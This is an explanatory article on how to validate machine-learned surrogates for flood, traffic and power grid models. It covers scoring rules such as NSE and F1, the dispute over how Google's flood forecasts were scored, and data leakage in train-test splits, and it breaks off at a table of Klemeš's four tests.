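# Validating machine-learned surrogates that replace physics models in flood, traffic and grid forecasting

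## What a learned surrogate is and what it replaces

Agencies that warn of floods, plan roads or run electricity grids rely on computer models of physical systems. These models start from the present state of a river, road network or grid and apply equations for how water, vehicles or power move through it. They estimate what will happen next, or what would happen if a bridge closed or a power line failed. Many of these models are slow, and others take a lot of skilled labour to set up. A machine-learned surrogate does the same job without solving the equations. Its developers take a flexible mathematical function with many adjustable numbers and tune those numbers on examples until the output is close to the right answers. The reference model is the physics-based model that the surrogate replaces or is compared with.

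A close fit to the training examples is a weak reason to trust a surrogate with flood warnings, so agencies ask for validation, which is evidence that a model is accurate enough for a stated use. How accurate it must be depends on that use. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) built a learned river model that raised no false alarms in tests for floods with return periods up to 50 years, according to ECMWF's *AIFL* (2026). (A return period is the average time between events of at least a given size, so a 50-year flood has a 2% chance in any year.) It also missed some floods, the rarest ones most often. A forecaster who wants every alert to be worth acting on might accept that record, but one who must decide whether to evacuate a valley probably could not, at least without a second model to consult.

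### The reference models

Floods involve two questions, how much water reaches the river and where it goes once it leaves the banks, and each has its own kind of model. For the second question engineers use the shallow-water equations (also known as the Saint-Venant equations), which treat the flood as a thin layer with depth $h$ and horizontal velocities $u$ and $v$. The governing balance is conservation of water:

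$$\frac{\partial h}{\partial t}+\frac{\partial (hu)}{\partial x}+\frac{\partial (hv)}{\partial y}=r$$

The depth at a point rises when more water flows in than out, and $r$ adds rain and subtracts whatever soaks into the ground. A companion balance for momentum sets the velocities. In the $x$ direction it reads

$$\frac{\partial (hu)}{\partial t}+\frac{\partial}{\partial x}\left(hu^2+\tfrac{1}{2}gh^2\right)+\frac{\partial (huv)}{\partial y}=-gh\frac{\partial z}{\partial x}-\frac{g\,u\sqrt{u^2+v^2}}{K^2h^{1/3}}$$

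where $g$ is gravity, $z$ the height of the bed and $K$ a coefficient that is larger for smoother ground. Gravity pulls the water down the slope of the bed, and friction holds it back.

No formula solves these equations for a real town, so a program steps them forward in time over a mesh of points. *Toward an Operational GNN-Based Multimesh Surrogate for Fast Flood Forecasting* (Mercier, Lapeyre and colleagues, 2026) describes a production model of the lower Têt, a river that runs through an urban area of about 100,000 people in France. Its mesh has 412,844 points, 5 to 10 metres apart along the river bed and embankments and about 50 metres apart in open ground. Simulating a 40-hour flood can take up to ten hours on 56 processor cores. Halving the spacing quadruples the number of points, and in many solvers it also halves the time step, which multiplies the computation by eight.

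For the first question hydrologists often use bucket-type rainfall-runoff models. These treat a river's catchment as a store of water $S$ that rain $P$ fills and that evaporation $E$ and river flow $Q$ empty:

$$\frac{dS}{dt}=P-E-Q,\qquad Q=\frac{S}{k}$$

The constant $k$ sets how slowly the bucket drains. Practical models chain several buckets together, for snow, soil and groundwater. They run quickly but take a lot of work to tune. Nobody can measure $k$ directly, so hydrologists adjust it and the other parameters until the model reproduces years of flow records from a gauge, then start again at the next gauge. The US National Water Model is more elaborate but has the same difficulty. Chaopeng Shen, whose team uses machine learning to tune for all sites together, told Meteorological Technology International that site-by-site calibration is "time consuming, expensive and tedious". Shen is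 promoting an alternative, but few hydrologists would dispute the description.

Road traffic obeys a similar balance. If $\rho$ is the number of vehicles per kilometre and $q$ the number that pass a point each hour, then

$$\frac{\partial \rho}{\partial t}+\frac{\partial q}{\partial x}=s$$

where $s$ counts vehicles that join from ramps, less those that leave. When 1,800 vehicles an hour enter a stretch of road and 1,500 an hour leave it, the stretch holds 50 more vehicles after ten minutes. To forecast with this equation a modeller also needs a rule that links flow to density: flow rises as the road fills, reaches a maximum, and falls once a queue forms. Solving the pair for a single motorway is cheap.

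The slow models in this sector are the ones that include people's choices. In an agent-based simulation, every traveller has a plan for where to go that day and how to get there. The program runs the day, scores each plan, lets some travellers change route, departure time or mode, and runs the day again, often for hundreds of rounds, until further changes bring little gain. A single scenario for a large region can take many hours to run. Because the outcome depends partly on random draws, careful users run the scenario several times. Before any of this, they must adjust the model until it reproduces real traffic counts.

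On an electricity grid the governing balance holds at every bus, a point where lines, generators and loads meet. The AC power flow equations state that the power injected at bus $i$ (generation minus demand) equals the power that leaves along its lines:

$$P_i=V_i\sum_k V_k\left(G_{ik}\cos\theta_{ik}+B_{ik}\sin\theta_{ik}\right)$$

$$Q_i=V_i\sum_k V_k\left(G_{ik}\sin\theta_{ik}-B_{ik}\cos\theta_{ik}\right)$$

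Here $V$ is the voltage at a bus, $\theta_{ik}$ is the difference in phase angle between two buses, and $G$ and $B$ describe the lines between them. $P$ is real power, which does useful work, and $Q$ is reactive power, which flows back and forth and helps hold voltages up. The unknown voltages and angles appear inside products and sines, so the standard solution procedure, the Newton–Raphson method, starts from a guess, measures how far the equations are from balancing, corrects the guess and repeats.

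Solving the AC power flow equations once takes little time, but operators must know in advance whether the grid would survive the loss of any one line or generator. The operator that covers 15 US states and Manitoba checks about 10,000 such contingencies every few minutes, or over a billion calculations a year, according to IBM Research's *From vision to reality*. The industry therefore uses a simplified "DC" version of the equations, which is fast but leaves out voltage magnitudes and reactive power. In a review of tools for rearranging the network, Great Britain's system operator, NESO, judged AC power flow still too slow for same-day or day-ahead decisions.

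A slow physics model can sometimes be sped up without machine learning. The Dutch grid operator TenneT had a security analysis that took longer to run than the interval it was meant to cover, so it ran many conventional calculations in parallel on an open-source engine. LF Energy's *Grid Security at Scale* (2026) reports that TenneT's standard analyses became at least ten times faster and that the first production release came five months after the project began. LF Energy hosts the engine and has an interest in its success, but the case shows that an agency considering a surrogate should also estimate the cost of improving its existing system.

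### Two kinds of network

The long short-term memory network, or LSTM, is the usual choice for river flow, and it looks a good deal like a bucket model. It reads the weather one day at a time and carries a list of numbers, the state $c$, from each day to the next:

$$c_t=f_t\odot c_{t-1}+i_t\odot\tilde{c}_t,\qquad y_t=o_t\odot\tanh(c_t)$$

The symbol $\odot$ multiplies each number in one list by its counterpart in the other. The "gates" $f$, $i$ and $o$ hold values between 0 and 1 that set how much of the old state to keep, how much of the candidate update $\tilde{c}$ to add, and how much of the state to pass on to the output $y$. A daily bucket model without evaporation has nearly the same form, $S_t=(1-1/k)S_{t-1}+P_t$, but it keeps a fixed fraction of its water, while the LSTM recalculates its fractions every day from the weather and its own previous output. *Using AI to expand global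 access to reliable flood forecasts* (Matias and Nearing, 2024) draws the same comparison with soil moisture and snowpack. It also describes Google's river model, which uses two LSTMs in sequence. The first processes a year of past weather, and the second starts from the first's state and processes seven days of forecast weather. The model uses the same tuned parameters for every river, with fixed facts about each catchment as extra inputs. The state need not behave like water, because its numbers have no units and the design does not enforce conservation of mass.

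A graph neural network suits systems that already are networks. It holds a list of numbers for each node (a mesh point, a road junction, a bus) and for each link between nodes, and updates both in rounds. In the version that Mercier and colleagues use, one round is

$$m_{ij}\leftarrow m_{ij}+\phi_e(m_{ij},n_i,n_j),\qquad n_i\leftarrow n_i+\phi_v\Big(n_i,\sum_j m_{ij}\Big)$$

In each round, every link updates its numbers $m_{ij}$ from the two nodes at its ends, and then every node updates its numbers $n_i$ from the sum over its links. The functions $\phi_e$ and $\phi_v$ are small neural networks, the same everywhere on the map, so the trained model can run on a mesh of another size. Information moves one link per round. On the Têt mesh, ten rounds would carry it no more than about 100 metres along the river bed, but a flood spreads over kilometres. Mercier and colleagues therefore stretch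 the mesh spacing eightfold and add a sparse set of long links. Their network predicts the change in depth and velocity over 30 minutes, and the result becomes the input for the next step. A six-hour forecast takes twelve steps, and an error in the first affects all the others.

### Where the training examples come from

The design of the network matters less for validation than the source of its examples. An emulator is a surrogate trained on the output of the reference model. An observation-trained model learns from measurements, such as river gauge records. They call for different evidence, and a line of arithmetic shows why. Write $E$ for the emulator's prediction, $M$ for the simulator's and $T$ for what really happens:

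$$E-T=(E-M)+(M-T)$$

Testing an emulator against its simulator measures only the first bracket, the emulator's error relative to the simulator. Mercier and colleagues test the Têt surrogate, an emulator, in this way. It produces a six-hour forecast in about 0.4 seconds on one graphics processor, while the full simulation takes about 180 minutes on 56 CPU cores. But if an embankment in the simulator were 30 centimetres too low, the emulator would flood the same wrong streets and still score very well. Measuring the second bracket, the simulator's error relative to reality, requires evidence from real floods, such as gauge readings, high-water marks or satellite images. If the simulator has already performed well against such evidence, that record also supports the emulator, but only for the conditions in which the simulator did well.

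The emulator's developers gain control over the examples. For the Têt, they took the 20 largest floods on record, reduced them to four typical shapes, and scaled each shape to 14 peak flows between those of the 2020 flood (1,000 cubic metres a second) and the 1940 flood (3,600). This produced 56 simulated floods, most of which have never been observed. At up to ten hours each, they represent as much as three weeks of computing, all done before any emergency. The developers can simulate more floods if a reviewer asks for them.

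A river model trained on observations has no simulator behind it, so its developers can check it only against measurements. AIFL, the ECMWF river model, is an LSTM trained on records from more than 18,000 river basins. Its weather inputs for 1980 to 2019 came from a reanalysis, a reconstruction of past weather that blends observations with a weather model. A second round of training used archived real forecasts from 2016 to 2019, because a model trained only on reconstructed weather can do badly with live forecasts, which have their own biases. ECMWF then tested it on 2,000 gauged basins over 2021 to 2024. Few of the world's rivers have gauges, and most stations record water level and convert it to flow with a curve that is unreliable in the largest floods. An observation-trained river model can avoid a hydraulic simulator's mistakes, but its errors are harder to trace to a cause, and it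 still depends on a physics-based weather model for its rain.

Surrogates are easier to validate for power grids than for floods. The AC power flow equations are close to exact for a grid in steady state, so the gap between the physics model and the real grid comes mostly from wrong inputs, such as an outdated line rating or a misjudged load. Anyone can also put a surrogate's predicted voltages back into the equations and calculate the power imbalance, called the balance residual. The equivalent check on a flood map is weaker, because the map can have the right total volume of water but put it in the wrong street.

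### Who uses surrogates, and for what

Learned river forecasts are in daily public use. The largest service is Google's Flood Hub, whose river forecasts come from the LSTM system described above. *Google uses news reports, AI to forecast flash flooding* (Wittenberg, 2026) reported that by March 2026 Flood Hub also issued flash flood forecasts in 150 countries. Gauch's slides, *AI for Global Hydrologic Modeling & Inundation Mapping*, show that the flash flood model is a recurrent network, related to the LSTM, that estimates the probability of flooding from the past week's weather, tomorrow's forecast and facts about a region. It was trained on news reports of floods, so a flood that no newspaper covered would presumably be counted as no flood. Both learned models run without a hydraulic or bucket model underneath, often in places that had no local forecast to replace.

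Public agencies have mostly added learned models alongside their physics models. ECMWF still runs process-based models for the European and global flood awareness systems and describes machine learning as a possible complement. *Operational use of the NASA SPoRT Machine Learning Hydrologic Forecasts* (Welch, Macneil and colleagues, 2024) describes US river forecast centres working with LSTM forecasts from NASA. *Integration and Evaluation of Operational Machine Learning Hydrological Forecasts in Reclamation Regions* (Read, Frans and colleagues) reports that the Bureau of Reclamation, which runs dams across the American West, has used a supplier's learned forecasts of reservoir inflow for power scheduling and for flood control at Folsom Lake. Some of the paper's co-authors work for the supplier, so it is better evidence that the forecasts are used than that they are good. CIROH's *Deep Learning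 Modeling and Data Assimilation Capabilities in the NextGen Framework* covers work to build an LSTM into the next US national water prediction system. The public flood maps in NOAA's *National Water Prediction Service*, available for 60% of the US population, are derived from the physics-based National Water Model.

By late July, China's water ministry had used numerical flow models to issue 503,000 station forecasts in the 2026 flood season, according to *洪水预报，是如何实现的？* (People's Daily, 2026). The hydrologist Wang Hao told the newspaper that large AI models still faced obstacles in data, computing power and algorithms, and that he wanted the physics of runoff built into them.

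For traffic, it is hard to find a comparable case so far of a road agency that has replaced its simulator with a surrogate, or even routinely runs one beside it. Surrogates of traffic simulators are probably still research prototypes. There are many learned traffic models in the literature, usually tested on recorded detector readings. Google Maps has used a graph neural network to estimate arrival times since about 2020, but that network is trained on observed journeys and answers a narrower question than a planner's simulation does.

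Grid operators are further along, but the learned tools they use are mostly not surrogates. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) lists learned forecasts of battery charge and of large flexible loads as tools that the Texas operator already uses, and neither replaces a power flow calculation. It lists faster optimal power flow, the search for the cheapest safe generator settings, only as a possible future use. PJM, which runs the largest US grid, already uses an AI tool to check the paperwork of generators that want to connect, according to *First GridAdvance Summit Explores Applying AI to the RTO* (Khan, 2026). Suppliers are more ambitious. The chief executive of ThinkLabs AI told Microgrid Knowledge in April 2026 that a pilot with Southern California Edison had cut the studies behind such connections from months to minutes.

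The clearest case of a surrogate replacing an existing grid model comes from Britain. Some stability studies simulate voltage waveforms in steps of millionths of a second. To model wind farms, they depend on compiled code from the manufacturer, which the grid operator cannot open and often cannot get supported. NESO's *Neural BB Phase 2* reports that a project completed in September 2025 showed a neural network could replace one such wind farm model and run about twice as fast. Because the original model was already a black box, the neural network made the study no harder to inspect. The second phase, from April 2026 to April 2028, extends the method to six models, and any wider rollout would come later and gradually.

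IBM Research and its partners give their 2026 solver, GENCO, a more limited job. It is a graph-based network that predicts the full AC state of a grid, and the team tested it on a year of operating data from Hydro-Québec's 1,200-bus network. It solves power flow up to 30 times faster than a Newton–Raphson solver, but its residuals are only about as small as those of the DC approximation. IBM Research does not offer it as a replacement for control-room tools. It recommends running most cases through GENCO, using residuals and limit violations to flag suspect or critical ones, and sending those to a classical solver for the authoritative answer.

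## Choosing the comparison, the score and the pass mark

Before an agency tests a surrogate, it must decide what the surrogate is for, what to compare it with, how to score it and what score is good enough. These decisions can affect the result as much as the model does. Google's global river model is probably the best-documented example. Its developers reported in 2024 that it forecast floods more reliably than the leading physics-based global system. In 2026 a group of hydrologists rescored its predictions under stricter rules and found that more than 90% of its alerts for 10-year floods were false. The findings can both be correct because the two groups defined a successful forecast differently.

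### Stating the use

"Forecast river flow" is too vague a use to test. A testable use might be to tell the duty officer, two days ahead, whether the river at the town gauge will rise above the level at which the flood gates must close. This specifies a place, a quantity, a lead time (how far ahead the forecast must come) and an action, which together determine most of the test. The tester has to run the model on the weather forecasts that existed two days before each flood, not on reconstructed weather, and score how well it predicts whether the river will exceed that level. A hydropower scheduler who wants the week's total inflow could use the same model but would need a different test.

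Li, Razavi and colleagues (2026), in *When are AI models ready for deployment?*, their critique of Google's model, recommend that after testers pick scores that match the operational need, they also vary the assumptions behind those scores and check whether the conclusion still holds.

### The simulator, the gauge and the model already in use

The supplier of an emulator may offer only a comparison with the simulator, which leaves out the simulator's own error. Suppose an emulator's water levels are always within 5 cm of the simulator's, and the simulator's are always within 30 cm of the gauge. With $E$, $M$ and $T$ again standing for emulator, simulator and reality,

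$$|E-T|\le|E-M|+|M-T|\le 5+30=35\text{ cm}$$

If an emulator is 5 cm from its simulator and the simulator is 30 cm from the real water level, the emulator may be 35 cm out. If these are typical errors and the two are unrelated, the typical total is $\sqrt{5^2+30^2}$, or about 30.4 cm. Cutting the emulator's own error to 1 cm would then gain almost nothing, and the agency would do better to improve the simulator. A town whose flood wall has 20 cm to spare could not rely on this emulator, however closely it follows the simulator.

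When no gauge record is available, it is more honest to claim less. *Historical hydrometric context and explainable multi-horizon evaluation of a GloFAS-derived discharge product* studies Babahoyo, a low-lying, flood-prone city in Ecuador. The researchers could not obtain a continuous local flow record, so they used flow estimates from a global model. They describe their result as emulation of that model's output and leave physical validation until someone obtains the station data.

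To decide whether to switch to a surrogate, an agency needs to run its current model on the same events, because comparing the surrogate with the simulator and the gauge doesn't show whether it improves on that model. For example, an operator who screens power line failures with the DC approximation learns little from the fact that a surrogate such as GENCO is faster than a full AC solver, because the DC method is already fast. A very simple rule is also a useful benchmark. On a large, slow river, the forecast "tomorrow's flow will equal today's" can score very well, and a surrogate that cannot beat it has no value at that lead time.

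### Scores for the whole record and scores for floods

Hydrologists commonly score a flow forecast with the Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency, or NSE:

$$\text{NSE}=1-\frac{\sum_t\left(Q^{\text{mod}}_t-Q^{\text{obs}}_t\right)^2}{\sum_t\left(Q^{\text{obs}}_t-\overline{Q^{\text{obs}}}\right)^2}$$

The score is 1 minus a fraction. The top of the fraction is the sum of the model's squared errors over all days, and the bottom is the same sum for a forecast that gives the river's average flow every day. A perfect model scores 1, a model no better than the average scores 0, and a worse one scores below 0.

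A model can have a high NSE and still miss every flood. Suppose a river runs at 100 cubic metres a second for 180 dry-season days, 300 for 180 wet-season days and 600 during a five-day flood, and a town beside it floods above 500. A model is wrong by 10, up or down, on every ordinary day and predicts 400 during the flood. Its squared errors add up to 236,000, against about 4,389,000 for always predicting the average flow, so its NSE is 0.95 even though it missed the year's only flood. Most of the variation in flow comes from the seasons, so the model scores well mainly by predicting the seasonal change.

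The Kling–Gupta efficiency, or KGE, separates three kinds of error:

$$\text{KGE}=1-\sqrt{(r-1)^2+(\beta-1)^2+(\gamma-1)^2}$$

Here $r$ is the correlation between modelled and measured flow, $\beta$ is the ratio of their averages, and $\gamma$ is the ratio of their coefficients of variation (standard deviation divided by average). Looking at the three terms separately is informative, but in the example $\beta$ is 0.99 and $\gamma$ is 0.95, so neither would cause concern.

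A model that never forecasts floods can even have a lower squared error than one that does. If a small river stands at 100 and jumps to 1,100 for a single day, a model that forecasts the peak one day late is wrong by 1,000 on both the day of the flood and the day after, so its squared errors add up to 2,000,000. A model that predicts 100 throughout is wrong by 1,000 only on the day of the flood, so its total is 1,000,000. It gets the better NSE, though most flood forecasters would prefer the late warning.

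Event scores avoid this by counting alerts. Set a flow that defines a flood, and let $TP$ be the floods that the model predicted (true positives), $FP$ its false alarms and $FN$ the floods it missed. Then

$$\text{precision}=\frac{TP}{TP+FP},\qquad \text{recall}=\frac{TP}{TP+FN},\qquad F_1=\frac{2\cdot\text{precision}\cdot\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}$$

Precision is the share of alerts that were right, and recall is the share of floods that the model caught. If a river floods ten times and the model issues eight alerts, four of them right, precision is 0.5, recall is 0.4 and F1, their harmonic mean, is 0.44. These scores leave out days with neither a flood nor an alert. If those days counted, a model that never issued an alert would be right on more than 99% of days.

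F1 treats a missed flood and a false alarm as equally bad, which few users would. The result also depends on whether testers calculate F1 at each gauge and report the median, or pool the events from all gauges and calculate one score. At a gauge with one large flood on record, recall can only be 0 or 1. Where the model predicted no flood of that size, precision is undefined and the gauge drops out of the comparison.

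### Fixing the pass mark first

A pass mark can come from the decision that the forecast feeds. Suppose that acting on an alert costs $C$ and prevents losses of $L$ if the flood arrives. Over many alerts, acting pays when

$$\text{precision}\times L>C$$

If closing roads and moving residents costs 100,000 pounds and prevents 500,000 pounds of harm, precision must exceed 20%. If the prevented harm includes deaths, much lower precision may be acceptable, at least until people start to ignore the alerts. Recall has no equally simple minimum, because the tolerable number of misses depends on whether another model or a human forecaster would catch them.

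The agency should write down the pass mark before anyone sees results. Testers who choose the flood threshold, timing tolerance and benchmark afterwards can nearly always find a combination that the model passes, even when acting in good faith. Road agencies and flood-map regulators already publish numerical criteria. A global flood service has no such criteria to follow, so its developers set their own.

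The pass mark can also be relative (better than the present model) or absolute (right often enough to act on). The two are easy to confuse, and the argument over Google's model partly reflects that confusion.

### Google's model and its critics

Nearing, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Global prediction of extreme floods in ungauged watersheds*, evaluated Google's LSTM on 5,680 river gauges. They trained it repeatedly, each time leaving out the test years and a tenth of the gauges, so that every score came from a gauge and a period the model had not been trained on. The benchmark was the Global Flood Awareness System (GloFAS), a physics-based system that ECMWF operates. ECMWF staff were among the co-authors.

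On nowcasts (estimates of the current day's flow), Google's model had a higher F1 than GloFAS at 64% of gauges for 1-year floods, 70% for 2-year floods, 60% for 5-year floods and 49% for 10-year floods. For 10-year floods, the two models tied at another 27% of gauges, and GloFAS had the higher score at about 24%. Google's forecasts five days ahead were about as reliable as GloFAS's nowcasts for floods of up to five years.

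Each model had some advantage in the comparison. ECMWF had calibrated GloFAS on some of the test gauges, and recalibrating it for every split would have taken too much computing. Google's model used two rainfall products that GloFAS did not take as direct inputs. This difference in inputs does not matter to a user who only wants the better forecast, but it means the result does not isolate the contribution of machine learning.

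The scores were modest in absolute terms. For 5-year floods, mean F1 in South America was 0.21 for Google's model and 0.15 for GloFAS. Google's model had its highest continental average, 0.46, in the Southwest Pacific.

Li and colleagues rescored the published predictions at 5,065 gauges. They object to how Nearing and colleagues set the flood thresholds, how late they allowed a forecast to be, the rarity of the floods they chose, and their use of GloFAS as the only benchmark.

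**Thresholds.** To decide whether a river reached its 10-year flood, a tester needs the flow that defines a 10-year flood there. Nearing and colleagues calculated two such thresholds for each gauge, one from measured flow and one from the model's simulated flow. They counted a hit if measured and modelled flow crossed their respective thresholds within two days of each other. The invented event below counts as a hit. O is measured flow and M is modelled flow, both in cubic metres a second.

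```
1,100                 O
1,000  ------------------------------------  10-year flood, measured flow
  900            O
  800                      O    M
  700  ------------------------------------  10-year flood, modelled flow
  600       O              M         M
  500                           O
  400                 M              O    M
  300  O         M                        O
  200  M    M
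  day  1    2    3    4    5    6    7    8
```

The river passes 1,000 on day 4. The model's forecast passes its own threshold of 700 on day 6, two days late, and its peak is 300 too low.

| Rule | Result |
|---|---|
| Separate thresholds, within two days | Hit |
| Measured threshold for both, within two days | Miss: the model never reaches 1,000 |
| Separate thresholds, same day | Miss on day 4 and false alarm on day 6 |
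| Measured threshold for both, same day | Miss |

Using separate thresholds for measured and modelled flows can also lower an accurate model's score. If the measured 10-year flood is 1,000, the modelled one is 950, and both the river and the model peak at 980, the model's correct prediction is scored as a false alarm. But when Li and colleagues applied the measured threshold to both flows, F1 generally fell, except for Google's model on 1-year floods.

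There is good reason to set separate thresholds for the model and the measured record. A model that always runs 30% low may still rank its floods correctly, and a forecaster who knows about the bias can correct for it. Other flood services have used separate thresholds for that reason. An ungauged site has no measured record to take a threshold from, so any warning there has to be based on the model's own history.

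Google's scoring also made low peaks likely. The network predicts a range of possible flows, and Nearing and colleagues scored the middle of that range. This middle estimate passes a very high threshold only when the predicted chance of such a flood is above 50%, which must be rare. An agency that benefits from acting at a 20% chance would want an alert at that level, and neither group tested such alerts.

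Li and colleagues accept modelled thresholds in some contexts, but argue that claims about real-world warnings also need checking against measured thresholds. They say that if a model fails that check where gauges exist, there is no reason to trust it where they don't. This is mostly right, but in the main results of Nearing and colleagues, the model had not trained on records from the gauges where it was scored. A version trained on a town's own record would probably have a smaller bias there.

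Which of the two positions is right depends on how the forecast is used. Separate thresholds fairly test a forecast that a river is about to reach a level it reaches once in ten years, because that is a claim about rank. They don't test a forecast that the water will come over the wall, which is a claim about amount.

**Timing.** When Li and colleagues kept the separate thresholds but required the predicted and real floods to fall on the same day, the median F1 for 5-year floods dropped from about 0.42 to under 0.20. F1 equals $2TP/(2TP+FP+FN)$, and the denominator is the number of predicted floods plus the number of real ones. Changing the matching rule does not alter that total, so F1 falls in proportion to the number of hits ($TP$). At a typical gauge, roughly half or more of the hits must therefore have been a day or two early or late.

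Nearing and colleagues gave no reason for the two-day window. It means that a nowcast can count as a hit even if it reports a flood two days late. Such a delay makes the nowcast useless on a small, steep river but may be tolerable on a very large one, where high water lasts for weeks. Same-day matching is too strict because the data are daily averages, and a flood that crosses the threshold around midnight can fall on different dates in the two records. A one-day window, or one that widens with the size of the river, would suit daily data better than either rule.

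The 2024 paper has "extreme floods" in its title but reports scores only up to 10-year events. Forecasts of very rare floods are hard to test because few records contain one. Only about 260 of the 5,065 basins had a 100-year flood. Li and colleagues therefore pooled events from all gauges to test Google's nowcasts.

| Flood size | Precision and recall, separate thresholds and two-day window | Precision and recall, measured thresholds and same day |
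|---|---|---|
| 10-year | 32% and 34% | 7% and 6% |
| 50-year | 21% and 21% | 2% and 5% |
| 100-year | 17% and 14% | 1% and 6% |

Even under the original rules, the model missed about six in seven 100-year floods. This is the most damaging figure in the critique because it does not depend on the critics' thresholds or timing.

The strict columns need more care. The "false positive rates" of 93% to 99% that Li and colleagues report are the share of alerts that were wrong, not the share of days on which the model raised an alarm. A few rivers may also account for much of the collapse in precision. If the model predicts three times the real flow on one river, perhaps because a dam upstream holds water back, it will repeatedly cross the measured threshold, and in a pooled score each crossing counts against the whole system.

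One defence of stopping at ten-year floods is that aid agencies release money and supplies at fairly low flood thresholds, so the exact size of a larger flood matters less once they have acted. Li and colleagues answer that plans in Zambia and parts of Europe use 20-year thresholds, and that officials need the likely size of a flood to decide whom to evacuate first.

**The benchmark.** GloFAS gives broad guidance across borders, but many countries have regional models tuned to their own rivers that often do better. Li and colleagues argue that beating GloFAS does not show that a model is fit for warnings, and they propose comparing it with continental and local models as well. Nearing and colleagues acknowledge that other systems exist and urge agencies to archive their past forecasts. Nobody can run the comparison without those archives. GloFAS is the right benchmark in a country with no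 flood model of its own, where it may be the only alternative.

Li and colleagues report that Google's model still beat GloFAS under both ways of setting thresholds, so it passes the relative test. Whether it passes an absolute test depends on the use, and for 50- and 100-year floods the evidence is poor under every rule tried so far.

In their conference abstract, *Importance of scientific rigour in validating machine learning models* (2025), the critics Razavi, Li and colleagues wrote that their analysis "clearly and unambiguously reveals multiple critical flaws". Their later journal article is more measured, and in it they thank Nearing and colleagues for comments on a draft. Nearing and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply by early December 2026.

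### Version 2

Flood Hub's river forecasts no longer use the model that Li and colleagues rescored. Google has raised the number of training gauges from 5,680 to close to 16,000 and added rain and temperature forecasts from GraphCast, a learned weather model, according to Google Research's *An improved flood forecasting AI model, trained and evaluated globally*. In *Extending Medium-Range Global Flood Forecasts*, Cohen, Amira and colleagues (2026) compared this second version with the first, with GloFAS and with GEOGLOWS, another physics-based global system, across 1,222 basins from 2016 to 2023.

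Version 2 had the best overall scores. In basins it had trained on, its median NSE was 0.83 for nowcasts and 0.64 seven days ahead. In basins it had not trained on, its median NSE seven days ahead was 0.48, compared with 0.37 for version 1.

Cohen and colleagues' main claim is that version 2 adds six days of reliable lead time in gauged basins and one day in ungauged ones. They compared version 2's forecast at each lead time with version 1's nowcast, and took the longest lead time at which a statistical test did not find version 2 significantly worse. This pass mark is weak because a test can miss a real shortfall when there is too little data. With 50 basins instead of 1,222, the same model might have appeared to gain even more days. A sturdier method sets the largest acceptable drop in NSE in advance, say 0.02, and requires evidence that the real drop is smaller.

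Cohen and colleagues reported only NSE and the components of KGE. They did not report precision, recall or F1 for floods of any size, although the 2024 paper had. Reviewers raised this omission repeatedly in the public reviews of *Extending Medium-Range Global Flood Forecasts*. Oliver Konold and Karsten Schulz of BOKU University in Vienna asked for errors in the size and timing of peaks, and for scores on floods of given return periods. They also pointed out that daily averages can smooth away the peak on small, fast rivers.

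The gap matters more with GraphCast. Cohen and colleagues found that it improved the correlation between forecast and measured flow but reduced the variability of the forecasts. They attribute this to training learned weather models to minimize squared error, which favours smooth forecasts. A smoother river forecast can have a higher NSE even though its peaks fall further below the real ones, as in the example of the late flood. Nobody has published the peak errors for Google's rivers, so it is unknown whether this happened there.

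One referee questioned the comparison because some basins may have been new to version 1 but part of version 2's larger training set. In those basins, part of the improvement would come from training on the local record, and towns without a gauge would not get that part. Cohen and colleagues had not posted a response to the reviews by early November 2026.

An agency can run its own test, because Google has released its modelling framework for national weather and water services to use in their own systems (Nearing and Cohen, 2026, *The next chapter in flood resilience*). A service could train the model, set its own thresholds and pass mark, and test it alongside its current forecasts on its own gauges. One referee noted, however, that the released code differs from the pipeline Google operates, so a good result with that code would not validate Flood Hub. To test Flood Hub, the service would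 need to score Google's public archive of past forecasts, which covers more than a million locations.

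## Testing on rivers, road networks and grid layouts the model has not seen

A water service that tests a flood model on its own gauges should hold back from training the kind of case that will be new to the model in use. That means the most recent years if the model will forecast next year's floods on a well-measured river, and whole river basins if it will forecast floods in towns without a gauge. A road planner who wants to try new policies on a familiar network needs a test on policies absent from the training data, and a planner in another city needs a test on a city absent from it. Many developers hold back a random sample of cases instead, which often makes a model look better than it will be in use.

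### How a random split leaks the answers

Conditions in a flood change little from one moment to the next. The table gives invented hourly water depths, in metres, for one street during two floods that both peak at 2.4 metres.

| Hour | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flood A | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1.1 | 1.9 | 2.4 | 2.3 | 1.8 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| Flood B | 0.2 | 1.2 | 2.2 | 2.4 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

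Suppose a developer has only flood A, picks hours 2, 5 and 7 at random as the test, and trains on the rest. A rule that uses no hydraulics and averages the values for the hours just before and after predicts 1.2, 2.1 and 1.25 metres, with an average error of 12 centimetres. When flood B arrives, the rule has no neighbouring hours to average and can only repeat flood A, so its average error is 58 centimetres. The random split therefore understated the rule's error on a new flood by a factor of almost five. A neural network can learn something close to this rule and still score well on a random test.

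Researchers call this leakage, because information about the test answers reaches the model during training. Keeping every hour of a flood on the same side of the split prevents it here. Simulated data can leak too. Khalifa and Fishbain, in *Deep Learning Methodology for Scalable Emulation of Hydrodynamic Flood Simulations*, cut each simulated flood into square patches. To get more training examples, they rotated and mirrored some patches and shifted others by half a patch width. A random split of those patches would have put overlapping ground from the same flood in both the training and test sets. They avoided this by holding back whole simulations for their final test.

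A random split is adequate when the cases are independent of each other and the model will be used on cases of the same kind, such as random changes in demand on a grid whose lines never change.

Leakage can also come in through the inputs. *Learned Response-Field Inertia Operator for HEC-RAS 2D Water-Surface Elevation Prediction* (Holmberg, Ioup and colleagues, 2026) sets explicit rules against this. It builds surrogates for four river models that run in HEC-RAS, a hydraulic simulator from the US Army Corps of Engineers, and splits each simulation by time. A surrogate may use the terrain and the water levels up to the start of the forecast, but no later simulator output. The paper allows future inflow and rainfall as inputs because a forecaster may have predictions of them. It labels the surrogates that use them, since a model that receives the whole future inflow has an easier task than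 one that has only the present water levels. The split by time tests whether a surrogate can continue a flood on the river that supplied its data, and gives no evidence about other rivers.

### Klemeš's four tests

Hydrologists had a scheme for testing models on unseen rivers long before they used neural networks. In *Operational testing of hydrological simulation models* (1986), Vít Klemeš argued that the right test depends on where the model will be used and whether conditions there will stay much the same.

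| | Similar conditions | Changed conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Same river basin | Split-sample test: tune on one half of the record, test on the other, then swap | Differential split-sample test: tune on dry years and test on wet ones, then swap |
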